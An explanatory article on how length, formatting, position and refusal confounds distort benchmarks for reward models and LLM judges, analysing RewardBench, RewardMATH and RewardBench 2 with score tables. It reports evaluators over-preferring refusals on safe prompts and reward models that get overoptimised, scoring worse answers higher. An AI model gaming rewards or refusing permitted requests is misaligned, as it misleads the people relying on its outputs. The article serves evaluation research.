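# Controlling length, formatting and order when building response pairs to test AI evaluators

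## How a test pair works and how a surface feature can spoil it

Developers of language models use other models, called evaluators, to tell good responses from bad ones by scoring or comparing them. Two designs are common. A reward model gives a single response to a prompt a numerical score. It starts as a copy of a language model, which developers train on people's preferences to produce scores. They then use those scores to train a chatbot further (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges now rate answers, compare candidates and supply training signals. An error in a judge can therefore pass straight into the next model.

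The usual test for an AI evaluator is a collection of response pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which the test's builders know to be better on the quality they care about. For example, a pair might contain working code and code with a bug, or a true answer and a false one. The better response is labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", but the evaluator does not see the labels. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench test set, has the reward model score each response separately and counts a win when the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gets 50%.

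The scores themselves have no fixed scale. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two responses. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response is short and correct. The other is longer, has bold text and a cheerful opening, and includes a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a public reward model, gave the false response −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. By the formula, that is only a 50.4% preference for the false response, but the test still records a loss. Because the false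 response is longer and also has the bold text and the cheerful opening, the test can't show which of these features, if any, affected the scores.

### Bias in the evaluator, confound in the test set

A surface feature is a property, such as length, Markdown or tone, that can vary without changing the quality under test. Whether a property counts as a surface feature depends on that quality. For example, a more formal tone doesn't change the correct verdict when the test is about a claim's accuracy, but it does when the test is about tone.

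Evaluator bias is an evaluator's own tendency to favour a surface feature. Xu and colleagues define it as a systematic shift in the evaluator's average score after an edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic. Some of their edits only add text around the answer, such as "GPT-4:" before it or a note after it that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. Researchers can measure this shift without labels for whether the answers are good.

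A confound is a surface feature that correlates with the label across a test set, so an evaluator can score well by following it. Because a confound is a property of the set, builders can find it without running an evaluator, for example by counting how often the chosen response is the longer of the two. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces many confounds to the way builders assign labels. If they label a response as better because a stronger model wrote it, the choice of model determines the label as well as the length and formatting. Even if every label in such a set is correct, the set can be a poor test of whether an evaluator recognises quality.

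The same paper compares two recent findings that seem to conflict. An audit of 21 judges, covering roughly 541,000 judgements, found almost no bias towards long answers. But on another team's set for calibrating judges, a rule based only on length reproduced the labels better than the judge did. According to the paper, both can be true because the problem is in how the labels track length, rather than in the judge.

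Chen and colleagues tested for confounds in five public label sets with predictors that use only surface form, which recovered between 55% and 67% of the labels. Only the low end of that range is close to guessing. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in labelled text, reports that length and formatting features still correlate with the label in parts of RewardBench 2, a newer set. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, though, none of 95 candidate features passed the statistical check.

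Either fault alone does limited harm to the score. An evaluator that ignores length gains nothing from a test set in which the chosen responses are longer. If length is unrelated to the label, an evaluator that favors longer responses loses about as many pairs because of that bias as it wins. But when the bias and the confound favor the same responses, the bias raises the evaluator's score. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts showing that the longer response is the chosen one in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. A test set from similar sources is therefore likely to favor the same lengths as the evaluators it tests.

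### Aligned and opposed pairs

The size of the effect follows from simple bookkeeping. Fix one surface feature, say length, and suppose that it is the longer response that the feature favours. A pair is aligned if the chosen response is the longer one and opposed if the rejected response is. Set aside the pairs in which the two are equally long, and let *p* be the share of aligned pairs among the rest. Then

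score = *p* × (accuracy on aligned pairs) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy on opposed pairs).

This identity holds for every evaluator and every feature, because it only splits the correct judgments into two groups and adds them back together. Suppose an evaluator gets 95% of aligned pairs right and 40% of opposed ones. On a set with *p* = 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. On a set with *p* = 0.5, the same evaluator scores 67.5%.

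| Share of aligned pairs (*p*) | Evaluator with 95% and 40% | Rule: always pick the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 20% |

The right-hand column is needed to interpret the 84%. That score is 34 points above random guessing but only four points above a rule that reads no content. An evaluator that guesses scores 50% on average, while one that follows length scores *p*, so the two baselines are equal only when half of the pairs are aligned.

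A little algebra separates the two faults. The amount by which a score departs from the score on a balanced set is

(*p* − ½) × (accuracy on aligned pairs − accuracy on opposed pairs).

The first factor describes the test set and the second describes the evaluator. In the example they are 0.3 and 55 points, and their product is the 16.5-point gap between 84% and 67.5%. If either factor is zero, there is no distortion.

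An evaluator that could not tell the responses apart would get half of the opposed pairs right, so a score of 40% means that something makes it favour the wrong response. An evaluator would produce these figures if, for example, it chose the longer response on 55% of pairs regardless of content and judged the other 45% on content, getting about 89% of those right. Real evaluators may not split into two such distinct behaviours.

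Some judges come close to these numbers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The feature it examined was informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 85.3% of pairs in which the preferred answer was also the more informative one, and on 26.3% of the others. That second group made up only 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%. When the researchers resampled the data to make the two groups equal, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

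The mixture can also decide which of two evaluators looks better. On RewardBench, Shinoda and colleagues split the accuracy of two reward models by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one:

| Reward model | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.14% | 77.93% | 86.68% |
| GRM | 89.94% | 89.34% | 88.96% |

The totals are about two points apart. The gaps between the columns are 17 points for FsfairX and less than one for GRM. Put these accuracies into the identity with *p* = 0.8 and FsfairX comes out ahead, at 91.7% against 89.8%; the ranking reverses once aligned pairs make up more than about 69% of the set. (GRM's total lies below both of its parts, which no weighted average of the two could do. Pairs of equal length, which belong to neither column, presumably account for it.)

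The gap between aligned and opposed pairs, which Zou and colleagues read as a measure of bias, could also arise because the opposed pairs are harder. In the image benchmark, for example, they may more often depend on a small visual detail that a judge would miss in any case. The edit-based definition of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the same answer with and without the feature. Test pairs can avoid it too if both kinds are built from the same underlying answers, as in RM-Bench, which rewrites each response in several styles. On RM-Bench, a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on a public preference dataset got 87.6% of pairs right when style favoured the correct response and 42.4% when it favoured the incorrect one. If the rewrites kept the content intact, harder questions cannot explain this 45-point gap.

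### Why order troubles judges and not reward models

Length and formatting are properties of a response, but position depends on how the test presents the pair, and it affects only evaluators that receive both responses at once. A reward model computes each score from only the prompt and one response, so the two scores are the same in either order.

An LLM judge that compares two responses receives both in a single prompt, so one must come first. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular place. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs about following instructions, and counted how often a verdict flipped when the responses swapped places. The rate was 32% for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for several releases from the developer MiniMax. More accurate judges flipped less, but this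 result comes from one dataset and one panel of models. Even the lower rates are too high to ignore, because one response in each pair is better, so every flip means that one of the two verdicts was wrong.

The identity also applies to position. If a test always shows the chosen response first and the judge tends to favour the first response, every pair is aligned and *p* equals 1. Running every pair in both orders makes *p* exactly one half. Position is the only feature that can be balanced without changing the wording of either response.

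A judge that grades one response at a time has no order problem either. It may also be less affected by surface features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that distractors such as assertiveness and verbosity swayed judges more easily when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. Separate scoring doesn't eliminate the problem, though. FsfairX scored the two answers about autumn leaves separately and still gave the false one the higher score.

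### Three remedies

The first remedy is to match the two responses in each pair on the feature, within a stated tolerance. Zou and colleagues did this for length in one experiment by keeping only answers within five words of each other. The second is a crossed design, which pairs every style of chosen response with every style of rejected response, so that the feature still varies but is no longer tied to the label. If the responses can't be changed, the remaining option is to adjust the score afterwards, for instance by giving aligned and opposed accuracy equal weight.

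These remedies do not all measure the same thing. Matched pairs measure how accurate an evaluator is when the feature cannot help or mislead it. A balanced mixture of aligned and opposed pairs also lowers the evaluator's score when it follows the feature to the wrong answer, and a biased evaluator can lose more this way than it gains on the aligned pairs. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained, for example, got 70.6% on RM-Bench pairs whose styles matched, but its accuracies on aligned and opposed pairs average 65.0%.

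## What went wrong in early reward-model test sets

RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, appeared in 2024. Its core contains 2,985 test pairs in 23 subsets, which Lambert and colleagues grouped into four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. They took most of the pairs from existing datasets and checked them by hand. This gave clear labels with little effort, but in many subsets one source supplied all the chosen responses and another supplied all the rejected ones. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also separated chosen responses from rejected ones.

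| Section | Subset | Pairs | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| Chat | AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
| Chat | MT-Bench Easy, Medium | 68 | Various models, rated 9 or 10 by GPT-4 | Various models, rated 1 to 5 |
| Chat Hard | MT-Bench Hard | 37 | Various models, rated 7 or 8 | Various models, rated 5 or 6 |
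| Chat Hard | LLMBar Natural | 100 | Preferred answers from older benchmarks | The answers that lost |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar adversarial (four subsets) | 319 | Answers that follow the prompt | Mostly answers to a similar prompt |
| Safety | Refusals Dangerous, Offensive | 200 | Refusals by GPT-3.5 | Harmful text by an uncensored model |
| Safety | Do Not Answer | 136 | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
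| Safety | XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusals | Answers that comply |
| Safety | XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Answers that comply | Refusals |
| Reasoning | PRM Math | 447 | Human reference solutions | Wrong solutions by a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| Reasoning | HumanEvalPack (six languages) | 984 | Working code | The same code with a bug |

### Strong models against weak ones

The AlpacaEval subsets come from a public ranking of chat models by how often their answers beat those of a reference model. In AlpacaEval Easy, GPT-4 Turbo (97.7% win rate) wrote every chosen response and Alpaca 7B (26.5%) wrote every rejected one. In one candidate pair for this subset, the prompt asked how to make chocolate chip cookies. GPT-4 Turbo gave a list of ingredients, ten numbered steps and a closing tip, while Alpaca gave one paragraph. Lambert and colleagues dropped the pair because both recipes contained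 errors, but an evaluator could have told the two apart by layout or length alone.

AlpacaEval Length was their check on this. They looked for two models that differed greatly in quality but wrote equally long answers on average, and settled on Llama 2 Chat 70B (1,790 characters) and Guanaco 13B (1,774). Equal averages still allow large differences within single pairs. Even so, the subset separated evaluators that looked alike on its neighbours:

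| Evaluator | AlpacaEval Easy | AlpacaEval Length | AlpacaEval Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 95.0% | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.5% | 80.5% | 99.5% |
| Beaver reward model | 98.0% | 63.2% | 100.0% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 99.0% | 41.1% | 96.8% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 9.0% | 65.3% | 25.3% |

AlpacaEval Length can reasonably be compared with AlpacaEval Hard. Both have 95 pairs, and the gap in win rate between the two models that wrote the responses is similar, at 40 points in Length and 45 in Hard. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model fell from 96.8% on Hard to 41.1% on Length, which on 95 pairs is hard to distinguish from guessing. FsfairX's score did not fall. So an evaluator could score high on the other two AlpacaEval subsets whether or not it could still recognise the better answer when average length gave no hint.

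Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small chat model, preferred Alpaca's response to GPT-4 Turbo's in 91 of 100 pairs. To score so far below 50%, it must have responded to some consistent difference between the two models' responses other than quality, plausibly length. For chat models of this type, the test computes a reward by adding up, token by token, how much more probable the model finds the response than an earlier version of it did. Lambert and colleagues report that these sums are large negative numbers, so a longer response may get a lower reward because it adds more negative terms. But Mixtral, which they scored the same way, did well on this subset. They also warn that the developers of both models did not document which earlier version the calculation should use.

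These scores show that the two responses in a pair differed in ways an evaluator could use to choose between them without judging quality. The way the pairs were built suggests that the distinguishing feature was length rather than formatting or thoroughness.

RewardBench's builders state that they designed the set so that chosen responses were similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. They published the average token counts for each side of every subset and wrote that the question needed more detailed statistical tests. A later analysis by Shinoda and colleagues partly supports them. In its results, FsfairX's total accuracy is almost midway between its accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer and its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. The two kinds of pair must therefore have been about equally common, though pairs of equal length make this estimate less precise,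 and always picking the longer response would have scored about 50%. It is therefore too strong to say that RewardBench's total score measured length, even if that holds for particular subsets and evaluators.

### Style as the label, and style against the label

In MT-Bench Hard, GPT-4's ratings decided which response was better. During checking, Lambert and colleagues noticed that the pairs "mostly entailed style differences, e.g. short vs. long answers", and they accepted a label as long as there was some reason for it. Authorship is less of a problem, because many of the same models wrote both better-rated and worse-rated responses. But a one- or two-point gap in GPT-4's ratings may reflect little more than its preferences in style. The DeBERTa reward model got all 37 pairs right, while GPT-4 Turbo got 32.

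The DeBERTa model got every pair wrong on two of the adversarial LLMBar subsets, 93 pairs in all. In most adversarial pairs, the rejected response answers a slightly different question in the same polished style as the chosen one. Lambert and colleagues write that such responses "superficially look high quality but answer the wrong prompt". An evaluator that rewards polish has no advantage on these pairs and gets many of them wrong. The same model scored 100% on another subset in the section, which suggests that it was following some property that the chosen responses had in that subset and the rejected responses had in the other two.

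The adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard, so a preference for surface features that raises a model's Chat score can lower its Chat Hard score. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. An overall score that averages the two sections hides this tradeoff. *RM-Bench* (Liu, 2025) found that even state-of-the-art reward models averaged only 46.6% on a test set designed to oppose style to correctness.

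The code subsets, a third of the benchmark, are the closest to matched pairs. The working and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens, which leaves almost no room for differences in length, formatting or author. Here too the DeBERTa model got scores that programming skill can't explain, 100% in Python and 0.6% in C++. The cause could be some regularity in how the bugs differ from the correct code, or a fault in the test run.

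### Refusals

Refusing works like a surface feature within a single subset of the Safety section, although across the whole section, whether a chatbot should refuse is a question of substance. In Refusals Dangerous, Refusals Offensive and XSTest Should Refuse, the chosen response always refuses, at least in part. In Do Not Answer, the chosen response is a harmless answer. In XSTest Should Respond, the prompts only sound dangerous, and the rejected response is always the refusal. An evaluator could do well on any one of these subsets by favoring or penalizing the wording of refusals, without considering whether the prompt was harmful.

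In the two Refusals subsets, the model that wrote each response is a second confound. GPT-3.5 wrote every chosen response, because Lambert and colleagues found its refusals more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. Dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, an uncensored model, wrote the rejected ones, because the researchers' first choice was inconsistent at producing harmful text. An evaluator could get every pair right by recognising either model's writing.

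The scores show what happens when the refusal changes sides:

| Evaluator | Refusals Dangerous | Refusals Offensive | Do Not Answer | XSTest Should Refuse | XSTest Should Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 82.0% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Beaver cost model | 99.0% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 99.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 76.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 16.8% |
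| Zephyr-7B-beta | 30.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 97.6% |
| PairRM | 9.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 95.2% |

The two XSTest subsets are the best place to look for a preference for or against refusals, because their responses come from largely the same pool of models. The figures here restate each score as the share of prompts on which the evaluator picked the refusal. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat picked it on 87.0% of the harmful prompts and 83.2% of the safe ones, so the kind of prompt made almost no difference. For ArmoRM the shares were 100% and 12.8%. The Beaver cost model picked the refusal less often on safe prompts than on harmful ones, but still most of the time on both (99.4% and 64.8%). PairRM picked it less than half the time on both (36.4% and 4.8%).

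Much of this is not visible in the section's average score. Beaver's Safety average was 81.8% and Tülu's was 83.9%, although Beaver got only about a third of the safe prompts right and Tülu got nine-tenths. One reason is that the refusal or harmless answer is the chosen one in 490 of the 740 pairs, so an evaluator that always picked that answer would get 66% of the pairs right.

Training data can shift this preference without making an evaluator better at recognising harm. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset, and Lambert and colleagues link the gap between the models' Safety scores to the removal of refusals from that data. Alpha scored 18 to 26 points higher than beta on the two Refusals subsets and XSTest Should Refuse, but the models scored within a point of each other on XSTest Should Respond.

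Putting refusals on both sides was a strength of the design. Without XSTest Should Respond, the Beaver cost model would have looked close to perfect. Lambert and colleagues used the contrast to separate balanced models from those that refuse too much or too little. But the contrast can't show why an evaluator scores a refusal lower. One safe prompt asks why llamas should not sit on the same aeroplane as white people. The chosen answer explains that llamas don't usually fly at all, and it is more than twice as long as the rejected one, which declines to give an opinion. If refusals are usually the shorter response, PairRM's scores could reflect a preference for long answers as easily as a penalty for refusing.

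The wording of refusals also differs between subsets. When none of the models had refused a safe prompt, the researchers inserted the stock sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." An evaluator that favours detailed refusals and marks down this sentence would gain on both unsafe and safe prompts. It would look balanced while partly judging how well the refusal is written instead of whether one was needed. This possibility is inferred from how the pairs were built, and the subset scores can't show whether it occurs.

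### Human solutions against a machine's mistakes

PRM Math pairs a human-written reference solution with a wrong solution by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. It counts for half of the Reasoning score, as much as all the code subsets together. Evaluators ranked very differently on the two halves:

| Evaluator | PRM Math | Range over six code subsets |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 92.1–98.2% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1% | 48.8–68.3% |
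| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 93.9–98.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1% | 94.5–98.2% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 34.9% | 75.0–84.8% |
| Beaver reward model | 8.7% | 54.3–67.1% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 4.3% | 0.6–100.0% |

A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by more than 22 points on mathematics but did little better than guessing on code. The Beaver reward model scored the wrong solution higher more than nine times out of ten on mathematics. Both results would make sense if the human and machine solutions differed in some visible way and evaluators varied in which kind they scored higher. Neither result looks like mathematical judgement.

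*AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematical models, describes that difference. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which it suggests "may partially explain" why accuracy on the subset exceeds 95%. The hedge is appropriate because we can't tell from the scores which feature the evaluators used. The chosen solutions are the shorter ones, as Lambert and colleagues intended. This removes the advantage of an evaluator that favors long answers, but gives the same advantage to one that favors short answers. Lambert and colleagues also list as a limitation that formats in the reasoning data might include spurious correlations.

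### How RewardMATH changed the test

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced RewardMATH to replace RewardBench's PRM Math subset. They argued that the chosen and rejected responses looked different because people skip steps in written solutions, and that a single wrong solution is too small a sample of the errors an evaluator might miss. They also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind PRM Math are incorrect. If even a tenth of the supposedly wrong solutions were right, an evaluator that judged only correctness would have to guess on those pairs and could expect to score about 95% at best. ArmoRM's 98.7% would then be suspiciously high. This argument is only suggestive, because the 20% refers to annotations in the source dataset and not to RewardBench pairs.

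RewardMATH replaces each human solution with a GPT-4 rewrite, which brings the number of steps closer to that of machine-written solutions. It pairs this correct solution with nine wrong ones from various models. An evaluator succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. *AceMath* reports that most reward models score about 30% or lower.

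Much of the fall from over 95% to about 30% comes from stricter scoring, which requires the correct solution to win all nine comparisons, so the fall doesn't measure how much style had helped. If the comparisons were independent, an evaluator that got 87.5% of them right would win all nine on about 30% of problems (0.875⁹). In practice the nine comparisons share one correct solution, which usually makes winning all of them more likely, so an evaluator that scores 30% probably gets somewhat fewer than 87.5% of single comparisons right. Most LLM judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, more because of coarse grading scales than style: they graded all ten solutions the same, and a tie counts as a loss.

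The change in ranking is better evidence that style affected the results than the low scores are. OpenAssistant's Pythia 1.4B, one of the top models on the RewardBench subset, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Extra wrong solutions lower every evaluator's score, but they wouldn't by themselves be expected to reverse the order of the best and the worst. A reversal would be expected if the two models had opposite preferences about the same difference in style. Kim and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, using designs that drew chosen and rejected solutions from both benchmarks. They concluded that reducing the differences between chosen and rejected solutions and adding more wrong solutions each made the scores more reliable. The scores far below 50% on PRM Math also suggest that style had an effect, because no extra wrong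 solutions were used there.

Authorship is still a cue in RewardMATH because GPT-4 wrote every correct solution, while the wrong ones come from many models. An evaluator that recognises and favours GPT-4's style therefore has an advantage, which may have contributed to the GPT-4 judges' better results.

### Did the scores predict training results?

A benchmark for reward models is useful if a high score means that the reward model will improve another model. Kim and colleagues tested RewardMATH and RewardBench against this standard by using reward models to optimise another model, called the policy. In the simplest method, best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a problem and the reward model picks one. The researchers then checked how often the selected answer was correct. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with these results, whereas RewardBench's math scores showed "almost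 no correlation". Reward models that did well on RewardBench, including Pythia 1.4B, often suffered from rapid overoptimisation, meaning that as selection pressure rose, the scores they gave kept improving while the answers got worse.

This is good evidence that RewardMATH is the more useful test, but weaker evidence that style was the reason. Some of the correlation may arise because RewardMATH resembles best-of-N selection, since both require an evaluator to find a correct solution among several machine-written ones. The human solutions are also a poor match for best-of-N selection, because a preference for human brevity has little effect when a machine wrote every candidate.

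A separate result supports the view that RewardMATH measures mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between eight open models' scores on a standard mathematics test and their accuracy on RewardMATH. All eight belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the models' general quality could account for part of the correlation.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that top models' scores on RewardBench as a whole correlated negatively with their results in RLHF training. Surface features are one possible cause among several. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that training can go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models. Even a test set without confounds could therefore predict training results poorly.

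### What RewardBench 2 fixed

RewardBench 2, which shares several authors with the original, has 1,865 prompts and usually sets one chosen response against three rejected ones. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and twenty models supplied most of the responses. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but some of the difference comes from using three rejected responses instead of one. An evaluator with 90% accuracy on single comparisons would get all three right only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

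The Math domain no longer uses human reference solutions. The researchers sampled ordinary model answers, used majority voting to find prompts with one correct and three incorrect answers, and checked every item by hand. In their table of top models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores highest in this domain at 89.8%, followed by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.2%; the best dedicated reward model scores 77.6%. On PRM Math, GPT-4o had scored below a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The two tests cover different models, but the new order is closer to what one would expect from a test of mathematical skill.

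In the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues mixed ordinary answers with answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two LLMs then labelled each answer, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. This makes the label depend less on which model wrote the answer, though the deliberately faulty answers are presumably still mostly on the rejected side. The domain for precise instructions uses programs to check constraints such as avoiding a particular letter, and the researchers verified by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways.

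In two domains, the chosen and rejected responses still differ systematically. In Focus, the chosen response is an ordinary answer to the user's prompt, while the three rejected ones answer altered versions of it. The researchers checked this method by hand, but not every item. The best reward model scores 98.4% on Focus, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap could come from traces the method leaves in the rejected answers, or from training the reward model on similar data.

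The problem is clearer in the safety domain, where each item has one response that refuses the request and three that comply. Only one response per item is marked correct, so it must always be the refusal. An evaluator that always prefers refusals would therefore score very well, and the newer set has no safety control like the older set's XSTest Should Respond to expose this bias.

The way the set was built may also explain the length and formatting confounds that *UNMASK* found in parts of it. The process has four stages: collecting prompts, sorting them by quality and topic, generating responses, and filtering the responses to fit each domain's criteria. No stage matches the responses on length or formatting.

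## Deciding which features to hold constant

Matching every pair on length and formatting would improve some tests but make others invalid. If a prompt asks for at most 50 words, length helps decide which response is better, and two responses of equal length can't test whether an evaluator notices when one breaks the limit. Builders therefore need to decide what the test measures before they match anything, ideally by writing it in one sentence. "Gives the better answer" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether a clear layout counts. "Gives the correct date" and "covers every step a beginner needs" are specific enough.

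Every other difference between the two responses falls into one of three groups. A feature is part of the quality if changing that feature alone could change the correct label, and the pair has to be free to differ on it. If changing it alone could not change the label, but it would normally change when a writer improves the quality, it is a result of the quality. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant, and builders should hold it constant. The same feature can belong to different groups for different prompts, so builders have to sort features for each prompt instead of following a rule such as "always match length".

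### When length is a result of the quality

Suppose a test is about completeness. Two different things can make a response longer, and a small causal diagram keeps them apart. Each arrow means "affects":

```
completeness → correct label
completeness → evaluator's score
completeness → length → evaluator's score
padding      → length → evaluator's score
```

The test should measure the direct effect of completeness on the score. If padding alone makes one response longer, matching the pair on length removes a misleading influence and costs nothing. If completeness makes it longer, matching interferes with the quality itself, because length is roughly a product:

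length = points covered × words per point

If a complete guide covers ten steps in 500 words and another covers six of those steps in 300, a builder who wants both at 400 words has to cut the first from 50 words a step to 40 and stretch the second from 50 to about 67. If the added words are useful explanation, the six-step guide may now serve some readers better, so the label that rates the complete guide higher may be wrong. If they are padding, the label holds, but padding becomes a confound, because an evaluator that marks padding down will pick the complete guide without detecting the missing steps. The builder could instead delete four steps from the longer guide, but then the pair would no longer test completeness. Holding constant something that the cause under study produces is a mistake statisticians call over-control.

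Published causal models of reward differ in how they classify length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide an answer's properties into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In their model, true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so once those are known, length adds no information about which answer is better. This applies to the extra length of a complete answer as well as to padding, so the definition doesn't help a builder tell when equalising length will damage a pair. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat length as partly informative. It contributes to quality through comprehensiveness, but is also associated with hedging and with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They warn that a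 correction which removes the informative part lowers true quality, and that weakening the correction generally doesn't fix this.

Srivastava and colleagues use a training method that could also check for length bias without altering either response. They attach a pair of answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer fits the new question, so the difference in quality disappears while the difference in length remains. A test builder could likewise pair the two guides with an unrelated prompt. An evaluator that still clearly prefers the longer guide is responding to something other than completeness, although evaluators may behave oddly when neither answer fits the prompt.

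### Desirability and amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, investigated why judges favor long answers. They split the perceived quality of a response into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure as conditional entropy (roughly, how much the text contains that the prompt doesn't already determine). They assume that perceived quality rises with the sum of the two.

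In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions. It then judged each version against its own ordinary answers, so winning half the comparisons means no preference. One version repeated the ordinary answer three times, which added length but no information, and it won less than half. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones at a similar information mass. Answers won more than half when the instruction asked only for more detail, and far fewer when it asked for concision.

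So this judge didn't reward length itself, at least when the extra text was obviously useless. A judge may still prefer a longer answer when the padding is less obvious. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to say whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

Hu and colleagues also had people compare the answers, first with GPT-4's ordinary answers and then with GPT-4 answers from the same 200-word length band:

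| Version | People's preference for it over ordinary answers | Over answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 29.56% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 56.02% |

Matching for length brings both rows about halfway to 50%, but this doesn't show that half of the preference was bias. People who reject a concise answer may be objecting to missing information, and comparing it with another short answer also removes much of the difference in information. The answers in the second comparison were also new texts, written to a word limit, and may have differed in other ways. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting or expanding an answer to fit a length can change its quality.

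The same caution applies to their results for reward models. All ten models they tested gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest, which they interpret as length bias. But people's preferences put the versions in the same order, so the averages don't show whether the models were rewarding length or useful information.

For a test builder, the split between desirability and amount of information is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information, and the paper defines desirability as the probability that the judge accepts the response, which is close to the outcome that desirability should explain. A test of correctness concerns desirability, so both responses should contain the same amount of information. In a test of completeness, the amount of relevant information should vary because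 it is the quality being tested.

### Three prompts

The following decisions apply the sorting to three kinds of request.

| Prompt | Quality to test | Length | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Suez Canal open? | The correct date | Hold constant | Hold constant |
| Write a full guide to replacing a bicycle inner tube. | Every necessary step | Let it follow the number of steps | Hold the layout constant, but not the number of list items |
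| Compare these three phone contracts in a table. | Obeying the instruction | Hold constant as nearly as the formats allow | Let the table differ, and hold everything else constant |

For the factual question, one response can say 1869 and the other 1859, with every other word the same. Neither length nor Markdown affects whether the date is correct. *CoLD* (2025), a method for correcting reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, uses similar reasoning. In its causal graph, a step's correctness and its length both affect the score, and setting length to a fixed value isolates the effect of correctness. When an error adds text, as the invented "autumn hormone" does in the answer about leaves, the builder can add a true detail of the same length to the correct response.

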